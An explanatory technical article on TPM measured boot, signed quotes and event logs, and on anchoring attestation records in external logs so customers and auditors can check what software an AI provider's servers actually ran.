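# Measured boot with external anchoring of attestation records for AI systems

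## How measured boot produces a record

Measured boot records the firmware and software that a computer loads as it starts. Each stage of the start-up measures the next before handing over control. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of code, configuration or data, a short number of fixed length that anyone can recompute from the same input and nobody can feasibly reproduce from a different one. A security chip called the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, accumulates the measurements and can sign a summary of them for a remote checker. The rules for these chips are set out in the *TPM 2.0 Library*, written by the Trusted Computing Group, a consortium of chip makers, computer makers and software companies. The current edition dates from March 2026. Because whoever runs the machine holds the record, some systems also commit it to a log or ledger elsewhere, which is known as external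 anchoring.

A company may offer an AI model as an online service and tell customers that its servers run a particular, approved set of software, perhaps one that keeps no copies of their prompts. The customers see only the model's answers. Asking the server what it runs is little help, because a server with altered software can give the approved reply. Customers, or an auditor or regulator acting for the public, need evidence that cannot simply be made up by the operator, the party that runs the machines and may want to hide something about them.

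*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the roles in such a check. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence and decides whether it meets a policy. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by sending or withholding confidential data. The verifier also needs reference values, which are the measurements it expects from approved software or firmware, and endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably. In one of the architecture's use cases, a manufacturer wants to keep its machine learning model secret from the people who own the devices that run it, so its server releases the decryption key only to a device that has passed attestation. The device is the attester and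 the key server is the relying party.

One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the architecture allows an operator to run the verifier that checks its own servers. A customer who receives only that verifier's verdict is still relying on the operator's word, however good the underlying evidence. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester obtains a verdict and presents it to the relying party, here the customer. In their background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, so it can choose one that the operator does not run.

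### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot restricts what may run. Microsoft says that during startup its Azure servers compute digests of the firmware, bootloader, operating system and kernel drivers, compare them with acceptable values, and do not load anything that fails the comparison. Measured boot does not block anything, and someone else decides afterwards whether the platform's state was acceptable. The philosophy in the 2019 edition of *TPM 2.0 Part 1* is that a platform may enter any state, "including undesirable or insecure states", as long as it reports that state accurately.

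For a remote verifier, a boot record is more useful than secure boot. Secure boot alone leaves nothing to inspect, and a server that started with it off may look the same from outside as one that started with it on. Secure boot also commonly approves code by its signature, which an old and vulnerable version still carries. *Attestation Security*, from the open-source attestation program Keylime, describes an attack in which someone replaces the bootloader with an outdated one that the vendor once signed, and the firmware accepts it. Attackers have done this successfully, and vendors cannot easily revoke the signing keys because many systems would then fail to boot. A boot record contains the hash of the bootloader that ran, so a verifier can accept current versions and reject the old one.

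Measured boot does not stop a malicious kernel from running, and the kernel may do its damage before anyone reads the record. Servers therefore commonly use secure boot as well, and the record can show how secure boot was set. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, Azure checks that secure boot was active, that the lists of trusted and revoked signatures were correct, and that debugging was off.

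A platform can record who signed a piece of code as well as the code's hash. Hashes alone are hard to check when dozens of suppliers contribute to one machine, because the verifier has to recognise each one. But a verifier cannot tell a sound release from a faulty one if it has only the signer's identity. *TPM 2.0 Part 1* therefore favours recording both where a verifier may later need to reject particular modules from a vendor it otherwise trusts.

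### One start-up, from the first code to the kernel

When a server resets, the processor starts running the computer manufacturer's code from a fixed place. The TPM resets at the same moment, which returns its boot registers to their starting values. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) forbids either reset without the other, because software that could clear the registers while the machine kept running could then fill them with a false record of a clean boot.

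This first code is the root of trust for measurement. Nothing runs before it that could check it, so a verifier has to trust it. The consortium requires that it be changeable only by means the manufacturer controls. Each component, starting with this one, must measure the next before transferring control to it.

The first code measures the rest of the platform's firmware, sends the result to the TPM, and starts the firmware. The firmware measures its own settings, any drivers that come with add-in cards, and the secure boot policy, then measures and starts the bootloader. The bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. On many Linux servers the bootloader is GRUB. According to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, GRUB also measures every command it executes and the command line it passes to the kernel. Measuring the command line matters because an option on it can switch off a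 protection even when the kernel itself is the approved one. Once the kernel is in control, Linux can continue measuring files as programs use them, using the Integrity Measurement Architecture.

The measurements go into Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which are TPM registers that software can extend with new measurements but cannot overwrite. Only a reset clears the ones that hold the boot record. A typical TPM has 24 PCRs, as SUSE's *Remote attestation using Keylime* notes, with a separate bank for each hash function the chip supports. SUSE also warns that machines usually arrive with the TPM disabled, in which case they make no record. The consortium's firmware profile assigns the registers as follows.

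| PCR | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first code, platform firmware and the manufacturer's built-in drivers |
| 1 | Platform configuration |
| 2 | Code of other firmware drivers and applications, such as those on add-in cards |
| 3 | Configuration and data for those drivers and applications |
| 4 | Boot manager code and attempts to boot |
| 5 | Boot manager configuration and the disk's partition table |
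| 6 | Measurements specific to the manufacturer |
| 7 | Secure boot policy |
| 8–15 | Measurements that the operating system defines |

The TPM has more PCRs than remote checking alone would need because the Trusted Computing Group separated them mainly for another use, called sealing. In sealing, the chip releases a stored secret only while chosen PCRs hold expected values. Grouping similar components lets an administrator tie a disk key to the firmware, for example, without also tying it to the partition table.

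The TPM does not choose what to measure and, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, depends on other components to supply the values. It cannot detect that a bootloader skipped the kernel or sent a false hash for it. The order of measurement protects the record, because the firmware measures the bootloader and stores the result in the TPM before a malicious bootloader can run and record false values. If a verifier recognises the bootloader's measurement as that of a trustworthy program, it has grounds to trust what the bootloader recorded next; otherwise, it should disregard everything recorded from that point on.

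Failures early in the chain are serious for the same reason. If the first code cannot initialise the TPM, a later program might initialise it and record a false history from the beginning. The Trusted Computing Group therefore has the first code make the chip inaccessible for the rest of the power cycle or, where the hardware does not allow that, disable or reboot the machine. If the firmware fails to take a required measurement, it must extend an error value into each of PCRs 0 to 7, so that their values no longer match those of a normal start.

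### The extend rule

Extending a register means replacing its value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement together:

new PCR = H(old PCR, measurement)

In a real TPM, H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The chip joins the two values end to end and hashes the result. The register stays the same size, but its value depends on every measurement since the reset.

As a small example, let H(x, y) be the remainder when 17x + 5y + 3 is divided by 101. This function is not secure, but it keeps the numbers short. The PCR starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 25 for the bootloader and 40 for the kernel.

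| Component | Measurement | 17x + 5y + 3 | New PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 17×0 + 5×12 + 3 = 63 | 63 |
| Bootloader | 25 | 17×63 + 5×25 + 3 = 1,199 | 88 |
| Kernel | 40 | 17×88 + 5×40 + 3 = 1,699 | 83 |

Swapping the first two measurements takes the register to 27 and then 17, instead of 63 and then 88. Measuring the kernel then brings it to 88 instead of 83. Because the same three components give a different final value in a different order, a PCR commits to their sequence as well as their contents.

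The toy function also shows why the hash must be secure. Suppose an attacker installs an altered bootloader whose measurement is 30. The unaltered firmware records it, and the PCR moves from 63 to 12. The altered bootloader then runs and can send the TPM any number, so it calculates the one that will produce the approved value, 83. It sends 56 in place of the kernel's measurement, and 17×12 + 5×56 + 3 = 487, which leaves a remainder of 83. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number, so the altered bootloader can add further measurements but cannot return the register to the approved value.

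### Why the machine also keeps an event log

A verifier can use a final value of 83 to confirm a guess about which bootloader ran, but can't identify the bootloader from the value alone. Confirming a guess may be enough on a machine whose start-up never varies. On real servers, however, firmware updates, added cards and new settings change the sequence, and each change produces a final value that looks nothing like the old one.

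The firmware therefore keeps an event log in the machine's ordinary memory, listing the individual measurements in order with a description of each. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces one from a computer running Ubuntu Linux, in which 136 entries went into PCRs 0 to 9 and 14. A verifier can look up each entry separately and reject one driver without having to recognise the whole combination.

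Ordinary memory doesn't protect the log, so anyone who controls the machine can edit it. The Trusted Computing Group states explicitly that the PCRs validate the log, not the other way around. In the toy example, the entries 12, 25 and 40 produce 83. If someone changes the bootloader's entry from 25 to 26, the recalculated value is 67, and the mismatch with the TPM's 83 exposes the edit.

The TPM does not authenticate the program that sends it a measurement, as Keylime's developers caution, so any program with access to the chip can append an event and the log will still match the registers. This gains an attacker little in the boot record, because the firmware writes a separator event into the log and the registers as it gives up control, and boot events that appear after start-up has finished make no sense. But a verifier cannot distinguish genuine entries from appended ones in the file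 measurements that Linux takes later.

At the handover from firmware to operating system, the operating system may copy the firmware's log before the firmware has made its last measurements. The copy then lacks events that the registers include. The Trusted Computing Group added a second table for these late events, and if the software collecting the log omits that table, an intact machine can appear to have been tampered with.

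The log can also supply reference values. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* has the administrator generate a policy from the log of the machine's current state. This is convenient, but it means that whatever ran that day counts as approved. If the server was already compromised, later checks will accept the compromised state.

### The keys that identify and sign

A verifier that receives a PCR value over a network needs a way to tie it to a real TPM. Each TPM holds an endorsement key that identifies it, and the manufacturer normally supplies a certificate for that key. If the TPM used this key everywhere, different parties could link everything the machine did, so the TPM signs its reports with a separate attestation key.

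*TPM 2.0 Part 1* describes a restriction on what the attestation key can sign. Every statement that the TPM generates about its own state begins with the same four bytes. When a program asks the TPM to sign outside data with the attestation key, the TPM rejects the request if the data begins with those bytes. Software on the machine therefore cannot forge a report and have the TPM sign it as genuine.

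A certificate authority must use a challenge to verify that the endorsement key and the attestation key are in the same chip. It encrypts a secret so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it, and attaches the identity of the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it has that attestation key loaded. If the authority gets the correct secret back, it issues a certificate for the attestation key.

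Once the keys are in place, a verifier can request a quote, which is a statement of PCR values signed with the attestation key. The signed statement also includes the TPM's clock and reset counters and a nonce, a fresh number that the verifier supplied. A remote verifier can therefore treat the PCR values as coming from the TPM, though the quote doesn't settle how much those values establish about the machine.

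None of these certificates has to identify the server. Keylime's developers note that the endorsement certificate contains nothing about the computer that the TPM is installed in. A verifier therefore needs something else to link the TPM to the computer, such as a platform certificate from the computer's manufacturer or an inventory that the verifier trusts. Every such chain ultimately depends on something that cryptography cannot supply. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a public-review draft, gives design reviews, audits of manufacturing processes and physical security as examples.

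Large operators already use measured boot to check their own machines. Microsoft requires each of Azure's millions of servers to send its boot log to an attestation service before it may handle customer workloads. If the log violates the policy, the service blocks the host's communications and opens an investigation, and the host can rejoin only after staff have finished the analysis. Microsoft both operates the servers and verifies their logs. This process protects Microsoft, and indirectly its customers, against tampering in the supply chain or the data centre, but it does not by itself give outsiders anything to check.

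### Confidential virtual machines

Much AI software runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others under the control of a program called the hypervisor. A virtual machine can have a virtual TPM, software that imitates the chip and records the virtual machine's start-up in the same way. But the cloud provider usually supplies that software too. Keylime's developers observe that no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs, so a customer typically has only the provider's assurance that one works correctly.

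A confidential virtual machine reduces that dependence. The processor protects the guest's memory from the rest of the server's software, including the hypervisor, and signs a report about the guest. The main item in the report is the launch measurement, a hash of the guest's initial memory contents that the processor's protected components take before the guest runs. AMD's version of this technology is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. The launch measurement and the TPM's PCRs are the two common sources of boot evidence on AI servers. The key that signs the report is rooted in the processor, so a verifier relies on the processor's maker instead of a TPM's maker.

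The initial contents are usually little more than the guest's firmware, so two virtual machines with the same firmware but different kernels can have identical launch measurements. A measured boot inside the guest usually records the later stages. In Continuum, Edgeless Systems' product for running AI models in confidential virtual machines, a bootloader takes over from the firmware and measures the rest of the boot chain, and a virtual TPM holds the measurements made at run time. The processor's report and the guest's measurements then form one chain, provided that the report covers the virtual TPM as well as the firmware. Otherwise the host could pair approved firmware with its own virtual TPM.

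Even then, a verifier may have to place some trust in the cloud provider. Keylime's developers cite Azure, where the guest's virtual TPM sits inside OpenHCL, a layer of Microsoft software whose security depends on a feature of Microsoft's hypervisor. They also warn that a malicious hypervisor could clone a virtual machine together with its virtual TPM, causing a verifier to mistake one copy's quotes for the other's. A physical chip soldered to a board does not have this problem. Neither the PCRs nor the launch measurement can be used to verify the state of the GPUs that do most of the AI computation, because GPUs start from their own firmware.

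### External anchors

The operator initially controls all of this evidence. The PCRs clear at the next reset, the event log is held in memory or in files that the operator can delete, and the operator can show records of good boots while withholding those of bad ones. An external anchor is a commitment to a record, held by a party or system that the operator of the measured machine does not control alone. The anchor need not contain the record itself, as long as it contains enough to check whether a record produced later is the one the operator committed to. Anchoring makes it harder for the operator to alter, remove or backdate the machine's reported measurements without anyone noticing, but it does not correct a measurement that was false to begin with.

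## What a signed TPM quote proves and what it leaves open

A quote is a short data structure that the TPM fills in and signs with its attestation key. Part 1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes most of the fields, which appear in every statement that a TPM signs about itself. A quote adds the PCR selection and digest.

| Field | What it holds | What a verifier can conclude |
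|---|---|---|
| Opening bytes | Four fixed bytes | The TPM composed the statement itself |
| Signer's name | A name derived from the signing key and the keys above it | Which key signed |
| PCR selection | A list of registers | Which parts of the boot the quote covers |
| PCR digest | One hash over the selected registers | Whether the PCR values sent with the quote match those in the TPM |
| Requester's data | Anything the requester sent, usually a nonce | The TPM signed after the requester chose the nonce |
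| Clock | A count of milliseconds | The order of quotes from one TPM |
| Reset count | The number of full resets | How many times the machine started afresh between two quotes |
| Restart count | The number of resumptions and similar interruptions since the last reset | Whether something short of a reset interrupted the run |
| Safe flag | On or off | Whether the clock reading might repeat an earlier one |
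| Firmware version | A number set by the TPM's maker | Whether the TPM's own firmware changed in a way that matters for security |

The quote contains a signed digest of the selected PCR values, not the values themselves. The machine sends the values separately, or the verifier recalculates them from the event log. The verifier then hashes them and compares the result with the signed digest. It also has to check which PCRs the quote covers, because a quote over PCRs 0 to 3 can have a valid signature and still cover neither the bootloader nor the kernel.

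The clock can't be relied on for the date or time, because the Trusted Computing Group leaves its starting point undefined and allows its rate to differ from real time by up to 15%. It can also stop while the machine is off, so the owner is allowed to set it forward to make up the lost time. Nobody can set it back without clearing the TPM, as happens when a machine changes owner. Clearing returns both the clock and the reset count to zero and normally makes the old owner's signing keys unusable. A verifier should therefore treat a fall in either number, or a new attestation key on a known machine, as a break in the history.

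The safe flag exists because the TPM may save its clock to permanent memory as rarely as once every 70 minutes. If the power fails between saves, the clock resumes from the last saved value and can repeat up to about 70 minutes of readings. The flag then stays off until the next save.

The reset count lets a verifier detect a reset between two quotes. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a machine that attests to approved software, moves into an untrusted state, carries out a transaction, resets, and attests to approved software again. The PCR values in the two quotes are identical, but the reset count has risen by one, so the verifier knows that the machine was reset, though not what it ran in between. If both the reset count and the restart count are unchanged, the quotes come from one uninterrupted run.

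### When the counters are obscured

Together, the counters and firmware version can be distinctive enough to identify a machine and to link keys that its owner wanted to keep apart. TPMs organise keys into groups called hierarchies, each with its own administrator. Quotes signed by a key in the endorsement or platform hierarchy contain the true values. For any other key, the TPM adds an offset to the reset count, the restart count and the firmware version. Each key has a different offset, which stays the same for the key's lifetime.

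If the offset for the reset count is 7,000, true counts of 41 and 44 appear in the quotes as 7,041 and 7,044. The verifier can tell that three resets separated the quotes, but not that the machine had started only 41 times before the first one. It also cannot compare counts across two keys, so an operator that replaces its attestation key breaks the visible sequence of resets. An auditor who needs that sequence has reason to ask for a key in the endorsement hierarchy. The firmware version is offset too, so the verifier can see that it changed but cannot look it up in a manufacturer's list of corrected releases.

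### What a live quote establishes

A live quote proves only that the TPM holding the attestation key had the quoted PCR values at some moment between the verifier sending the nonce and receiving the quote. If a verifier sends an unpredictable nonce at 14:00:00 and receives a valid quote containing it at 14:00:02, the TPM had those values at some moment in those two seconds.

A signed TPM quote covers everything measured into the quoted registers since the last reset, but the machine could reboot into different software right after signing. Proof that the quote is recent also depends on the verifier's nonce being hard to guess. An operator that knows tomorrow's nonce can have the TPM sign it today, during an approved boot, and keep the quote until the verifier asks for it.

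A quote already makes edits to the event log detectable, because an edited log no longer reproduces the signed digest. This check needs no outside party and works as well on a quote and log saved last year as on fresh ones. Suppose a provider also puts a hash of every event log on a blockchain. If someone edits a log after it is hashed, both the blockchain and the quote expose the change. If someone edits it before then, the blockchain holds the hash of the altered version, and only the quote exposes the change. External anchoring should therefore not be credited with catching edited logs, and its value has to come from questions that a valid quote and a matching log cannot settle.

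### Deleted records of past boots

Ordinary attestation keeps little history. According to Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023), Keylime's verifier normally overwrites each record after reaching its verdict, and each new verdict replaces the last. Red Hat proposed keeping the records, arguing that a quote's signature protects it against later alteration.

A signed TPM quote cannot prevent its own deletion. Suppose an AI provider keeps all its quotes, and one weekend in March an engineer starts twelve servers with a kernel that copies customers' prompts to disk. If a customer asks for the spring's records in June, the provider can leave out that weekend's quotes, and the ones it hands over will still verify.

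A careful auditor might notice the reset count jump between Friday and Monday, but this would show only how many boots were missing, not what they ran. No jump appears if the provider withholds every record after a certain date, or all the records of a server the customer doesn't know about. If the provider had deposited a hash of each record with an outside party as soon as the record existed, the customer could compare that list with the folder and ask for what was missing. The provider might still refuse or say that it had lost the files, and the hashes would not reveal their contents, but the provider could not deny that the files had existed.

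### Boots that nobody quoted

A TPM produces a quote only when a program requests one. Suppose the provider's verifier checks a server at 09:00 and 21:00 each day. At 10:00 staff restart the server with the prompt-copying kernel, and at 20:00 they restart it with the approved one. Both checks pass, and the 20:00 restart erased the registers that held the evidence, so no later quote can include it.

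The evening quote's reset count is two higher than the morning's, so the machine started twice between the two quotes. The evening quote covers the second start, but the verifier has no quote for the first. A customer who first connects that evening has no earlier count to compare and sees nothing unusual.

An external anchor could give that customer the morning's count, but not the missing measurements, because no record of them ever reached it. To deal with this case, a provider has to penalize skipping the record, for example by having an independent key server withhold the model's decryption key until the current boot's record is stored externally. Without such a rule, anchoring proves only that the stored records have not changed.

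### Records without an independent date

A provider promises a hospital that from 1 July its servers will run a release that stores no prompts, but it doesn't install the release until 20 August. In October the hospital asks for proof, and the provider produces a quote with the right PCR values in a file dated 1 July.

The signature is genuine. The hospital cannot use the nonce to date the quote, because the provider's own verifier chose it and nobody else knows when. The clock reading is in milliseconds, and the provider, which also controls the machine, supplies the conversion to a date. The Trusted Computing Group calculates that, in the worst case, someone with the owner's authorisation could make the clock run 32.5% fast or slow, or almost ten days in a month. The same person could jump the clock forward by any amount, or hold it nearly still by switching the machine on briefly and then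 cutting the power.

The TPM's clock guarantees only that events logged more than a millisecond apart stay in the right order, except across breaks that the counters show, and that no one can forge a reading earlier than the clock's current time. The Trusted Computing Group, which designed the TPM, suggests that software establish actual dates by occasionally having an outside time-stamping service countersign the clock and counters. This provides a small external anchor, so a verifier can estimate the dates of quotes that fall between two countersigned readings.

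An outside timestamp shows the latest date on which a record could have been made. That is enough for the hospital, since a record lodged by 1 July could not have come from an installation in August. But it does not prevent an operator from lodging an old quote as new. To rule that out, the nonce must include an outside value that nobody could have known earlier.

### Different lists of approved software

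The quote doesn't show whether the software is approved. To determine that, the verifier needs reference values, which it often gets from the provider. In its draft attestation framework, the Trusted Computing Group expects independent verifiers to reach the same result only if they use the same inputs, and it notes that differences in policy can still lead them to different results.

A provider can exploit this without falsifying any quote. It can give a regulator a list containing only build A, along with A's source code and quotes from servers running A. It can then give customers a list that also contains build B, labelled as a routine update, and send their traffic to servers running B, which stores prompts. Both the regulator's and the customers' checks pass. The regulator and customers would discover the problem only by comparing lists, and they may have no reason to talk to each other.

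The provider can also change the list of approved measurements over time. After an incident, it might add the offending measurement and claim that the measurement had been approved all along. For records that will be checked again later, Red Hat therefore requires that nobody can alter a policy once it has been in force, even the people who wrote it. A stored quote doesn't reveal such a change, because it is equally valid under either list. An external anchor helps only if it shows everyone the same list, since a ledger could otherwise show one version to the regulator and another to customers.

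### A key linked to the wrong machine

A provider might keep one clean server and run altered software on all the others. When a verifier sends a nonce to a production server, that server passes it to the clean one and returns the clean server's quote. The quote is fresh and comes from a real TPM, but the verifier wrongly believes that the TPM is in the production server.

By default, Keylime's server components do not check which machine a TPM belongs to. When a machine joins, the Keylime program running on it registers the TPM's keys under an identifier that the program generates at random or the operator supplies. The developers warn that the program cannot be trusted to report the right identifier. They suggest stronger arrangements, such as tying the attestation key to a device identity certificate from the manufacturer that contains the machine's serial number.

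Even with a serial number, a customer can't be sure that this particular machine answered the prompt. The Trusted Computing Group's draft describes a chain of three statements that could provide that assurance. The maker of the root of trust vouches that the component is securely built into the platform and protects its key. The root of trust signs evidence about the measuring software, including that software's key. The measuring software then signs evidence about the application, including the application's key. If the application uses that key to terminate the customer's encrypted connection, the evidence and the answers come from the same machine.

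The link can also fail inside the TPM. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (August 2026) disclosed a flaw, found by Intel researchers, that could allow an attacker to obtain a certificate for a false attestation key and use that key to sign fraudulent quotes. The notice lists AMD and Intel as affected, but the status of most of the 37 vendors was still unknown. libtpms, a library for software TPMs, was unaffected because of an earlier fix. The attack requires privileged access to the TPM, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but an operator already has that access.

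The flaw was present in every revision of the reference code up to the 2025 edition, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026). The consortium tells certificate authorities to confirm that a key was not loaded from outside the TPM, a check that works even on chips without the fix. It also recommends checking the firmware version. An authority that issued certificates to affected TPMs without these checks may have certified false keys, so every stored quote signed with a key certified this way is equally in doubt.

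Anchoring the pairing of endorsement key and attestation key when a machine joins prevents the operator from secretly substituting another pairing later. As Red Hat points out, it also lets an auditor identify the records that depend on a registration later found to be bad. However, anchoring does not correct a pairing that was already false when the machine joined.

### An operator that checks itself

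The provider's website shows a green badge indicating that every server passed attestation this morning. The provider's own verifier issued the passes under a policy that makes an exception for any kernel from one internal team. The quotes are real, and the verifier applied its policy correctly.

When one organisation holds several attestation roles, outsiders cannot see the messages between those roles. The Trusted Computing Group's draft treats these messages as internal, assumes that the channel is trusted, and leaves the channel's design out of scope.

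The direct remedy is for the customer or an auditor to send a nonce and check the resulting quote and log against its own policy. Providers may resist because these records describe their systems in detail. Red Hat calls the records extremely sensitive, but says that sharing selected ones exposes less than letting someone into the data centre would. The records use open formats, so an auditor can rerun the check later with tools unrelated to Keylime.

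Such a replay proves little unless the provider committed to the evidence and the policy before it knew that anyone would check them. An anchor can record that commitment. If the provider anchors only the verdicts, the ledger permanently records the green badge, but the exception in the policy stays hidden.

### The quote and the anchor compared

In the table, a live quote is one that an outside verifier requests with its own nonce. A stored quote is one of a series that the operator keeps with event logs and later hands over. The anchor is assumed to receive a hash of each record promptly and to show everyone the same history. The last row covers firmware that sends the TPM false measurements and thieves who copy an attestation key, since both can produce records that pass every check described so far.

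| Threat | Caught by a live quote | Caught by a stored quote | Caught only with an external anchor | Caught by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event log | Yes | Yes | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Old quote presented as a current one | Yes, by the nonce | Often, by a repeated nonce or a clock out of order | Nothing more | An old quote never shown before, if its nonce has no outside date |
| Deleted record of a past boot | No | Only as a gap in the reset count, if later quotes survive | Which record is missing, even if it was the latest | What the record contained, if no copy survives |
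| Unapproved boot that nobody quoted | Only as a rise in the reset count, if the verifier knows the earlier count | Only as a gap in the reset count | An earlier count for verifiers that had none | What the machine ran |
| Backdated record | Does not arise | No, only the order of quotes | Yes, by the latest possible date | An old quote lodged as new, if its nonce has no outside date |
| Different reference values for different verifiers | No | No | Yes | Faults in software that everyone approved |
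| Key pairing changed after the machine joined | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Key linked to the wrong machine from the start | No | No | No | Yes |
| Operator as the only verifier | Yes, since an outsider does the checking | Yes, for the records handed over | Evidence or policy replaced before an audit | A wrong verdict, if outsiders never see the evidence |
| False measurements or a stolen key | No | No | No | Yes |

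## Choosing which records to place outside the machine

The threats that can be detected only with an external anchor involve different records. A customer needs a public list of releases to check for a secret build, and the records of a particular weekend's boots to check whether the provider has left that weekend out of its logs. A provider could anchor every record, but some kinds are far more numerous or disclose far more than others.

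Suppose an AI provider has 1,000 servers, issues two software releases a month, changes its attestation policy once a week, and restarts each server once a month.

| Record | Entries a year | Sensitivity of the full record | Question an outsider can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved releases and their reference values | About 24 | Low | Did everyone get the same list of approved software? |
| Policy in force | About 52 | Moderate | Which rules applied on a given date? |
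| Link between endorsement key and attestation key | 1,000 at the start, then one per change | Moderate, since it identifies machines | Which TPM signed this quote? |
| Quotes and event logs | 12,000 at one per boot | High | What did this machine start, and is a record missing? |
| Verifier's verdicts | 12,000 at one per boot | Low for passes, high for failures | What did the provider's verifier conclude at the time? |

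An anchor usually needs only a hash, so a record's sensitivity matters mainly when an auditor asks to see the record itself. But someone can work out a short record from its hash. If a verdict consists of a server's name, a date and the word "pass" or "fail", anyone who knows the name and date can hash both versions and see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

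### What each record is good for

A release entry holds the hash of an approved build, signed by its publisher, and ideally the measurements that the build should produce at start-up. Sigsum logs signed checksums in this way, and its *Getting started* explains that its monitoring program detects any logged use of a signing key. If the provider shows build A to a regulator and build B to its customers, both builds appear in the log and the regulator can ask about B, but only if the customers' software rejects builds that are missing from the log. Such logs already operate at scale. OpenSSF's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) lists the checksum database of the Go programming language and a log for the firmware of Google's Pixel phones. A release entry does not show that any server ran the build.

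The policy, as Red Hat describes it, includes a list of hashes and an inventory of the machines, with each one's endorsement key, make, memory, network addresses and position in the data centre. Few providers would publish that, so they would log a hash or signature of the policy and show the text to an auditor. The log entry should also give the policy's start date and identify the policy it replaces, so that readers can tell which one applied on a given day. Ferraiuolo, Behjati and colleagues at Google have proposed a related approach for software supply chains, called Policy Transparency. They want policies that anyone can verify, that show where information comes from and whom the reader has to trust, and that leave discoverable evidence of abuse.

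A record linking an attestation key to an endorsement key lets an auditor trace a quote to a particular TPM. The full set of links also lists the machines, so the auditor knows which servers should have records. If the provider left a server off the list, it could not use that server for customers whose software accepts only registered keys. Publishing endorsement keys would reveal the size of the fleet and let outsiders recognise a machine wherever it appeared, which is a reason to log a hash of each key combined with a random number instead.

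The volume of quotes to store depends on how many the provider anchors. Keylime's manual for release 7.14.2 (Keylime, 2026) lists the verifier's default polling interval as 2, without a unit. Sample output in Red Hat's documentation shows a failed quote two seconds after the last successful check, which suggests the unit is seconds. At that rate, one server could produce 43,200 quotes a day, and 1,000 servers could produce almost 16 billion a year.

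Most of those quotes add little, because each one covers everything measured since the last reset and makes earlier quotes of the same registers from that boot largely redundant. A quote taken soon after start-up captures the boot, and one taken shortly before shutdown also captures whatever the machine measured while running. A crash would prevent that final quote, so a provider that cares about run-time measurements needs quotes in between. It can hash an hour's quotes together and anchor the resulting hash.

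Verdicts are the easiest records to publish but the weakest evidence. In Red Hat's sample output, a Keylime verdict consists of the machine's state, a count of attestations, the times of the last quote and the last success, and a failure event such as an invalid PCR 0. Nobody can tell from this whether the verifier was right. Keylime's default measured boot policy is "accept-all", and a pass under that policy is no evidence of what started. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime verifier* also tells operators to keep the verifier secure and under their own control, which is sound advice for protecting a data centre but means that outsiders must rely on the operator's assessment of its own machines.

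Anchored verdicts still help establish what a provider knew. Suppose the provider anchored a failure verdict for server 7 on 3 May, and the server kept answering customers until 9 May. If the provider later claims it learned of the fault on 9 May, an auditor who obtains the verdict can refute that claim.

### Keylime's durable attestation

Keylime divides the work between two server programs. The registrar records each machine's keys and, according to SUSE, checks that the attestation key belongs to the endorsement key. The verifier collects quotes and event logs and applies the policy. Red Hat's 2023 proposal, durable attestation, would keep these records so that someone could repeat the check months later.

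The design puts only some records in a log. Whoever is responsible for a policy signs it, and the signature goes into Rekor, a tamper-resistant ledger from the open-source project Sigstore. The registrar automatically signs each link between an endorsement key and an attestation key, and that signature also goes into Rekor. The quotes, boot event logs and Linux's file measurements go into storage without a log entry.

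Suppose an auditor wants to know in October whether server 7 was running approved software on 12 May. Under Red Hat's procedure, the auditor would do the following:

1. Obtain the server's registration record, its stored quotes and event logs, and the policies.
2. Check the registration record's signature against Rekor, and take the attestation key from the record.
3. Verify each quote with that key, and look for repeated nonces or clock readings out of order.
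4. Use the verified quote to authenticate the event log and the rest of the record.
5. Retrieve the policy for 12 May and check its signature against Rekor.
6. Apply the policy to the record and reach a verdict.

The result should match the verdict from May. Red Hat points out that the existing verifier code can do this without modification, and that the auditor can also substitute a different policy. If a kernel turns out to have a flaw, for example, the auditor could find the first and last time each server ran it, or calculate how many machines would have passed under stricter rules. The design doesn't need to log the verdict, because anyone with the evidence and the policy can recompute it.

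Red Hat described the work as underway in April 2023 and expected it to be an experimental option in the short term. According to a manual page from Keylime (2025), the verifier "optionally performs" durable attestation, and the June 2026 manual for release 7.14.2 still lists the feature's settings for both the verifier and the registrar. These include addresses for a permanent store, a transparency log and a time-stamping service, all empty by default. The registrar's default list of items to sign contains the endorsement key, the attestation key and the endorsement certificate. The verifier's list is empty, which fits the decision not to log quotes.

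Keylime still ships with the settings, but an operator has to fill them in, and the manual's user guide has no chapter on the feature. Red Hat hoped the feature would become the default way to run Keylime, but it has not. Anyone planning to rely on it should first confirm on a test machine that entries reach the log and that an old record replays correctly.

### Whether signed quotes need a log

Red Hat considered logging the quotes as well but argued that this was unnecessary. The TPM's signature already exposes alterations. If an operator replaced an inconvenient record with a copy of an earlier one, the copy would repeat a nonce and its clock reading would be out of sequence. Red Hat concludes that nobody needs to trust the verifier any longer.

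The argument is right about alteration and copying, but it does not cover deletion. If an operator removes a record without replacing it, the remaining quotes still verify. Even if the reset count shows a gap, the auditor cannot tell whether the operator deleted a record or never made one. An entry in an outside log would show that the record had been made.

A second gap is that the TPM's clock puts the quotes in order but doesn't give their calendar dates, which the auditor needs to pick the right policy for the replay. Suppose the May policy forbids a debugging kernel, the June policy allows it, and a server ran that kernel in May. If the operator labels the record 3 June, the replay wrongly passes it, even though the quote is genuine and both policies are in Rekor. The clock shows which records came before and after this one, but the operator supplied their dates too.

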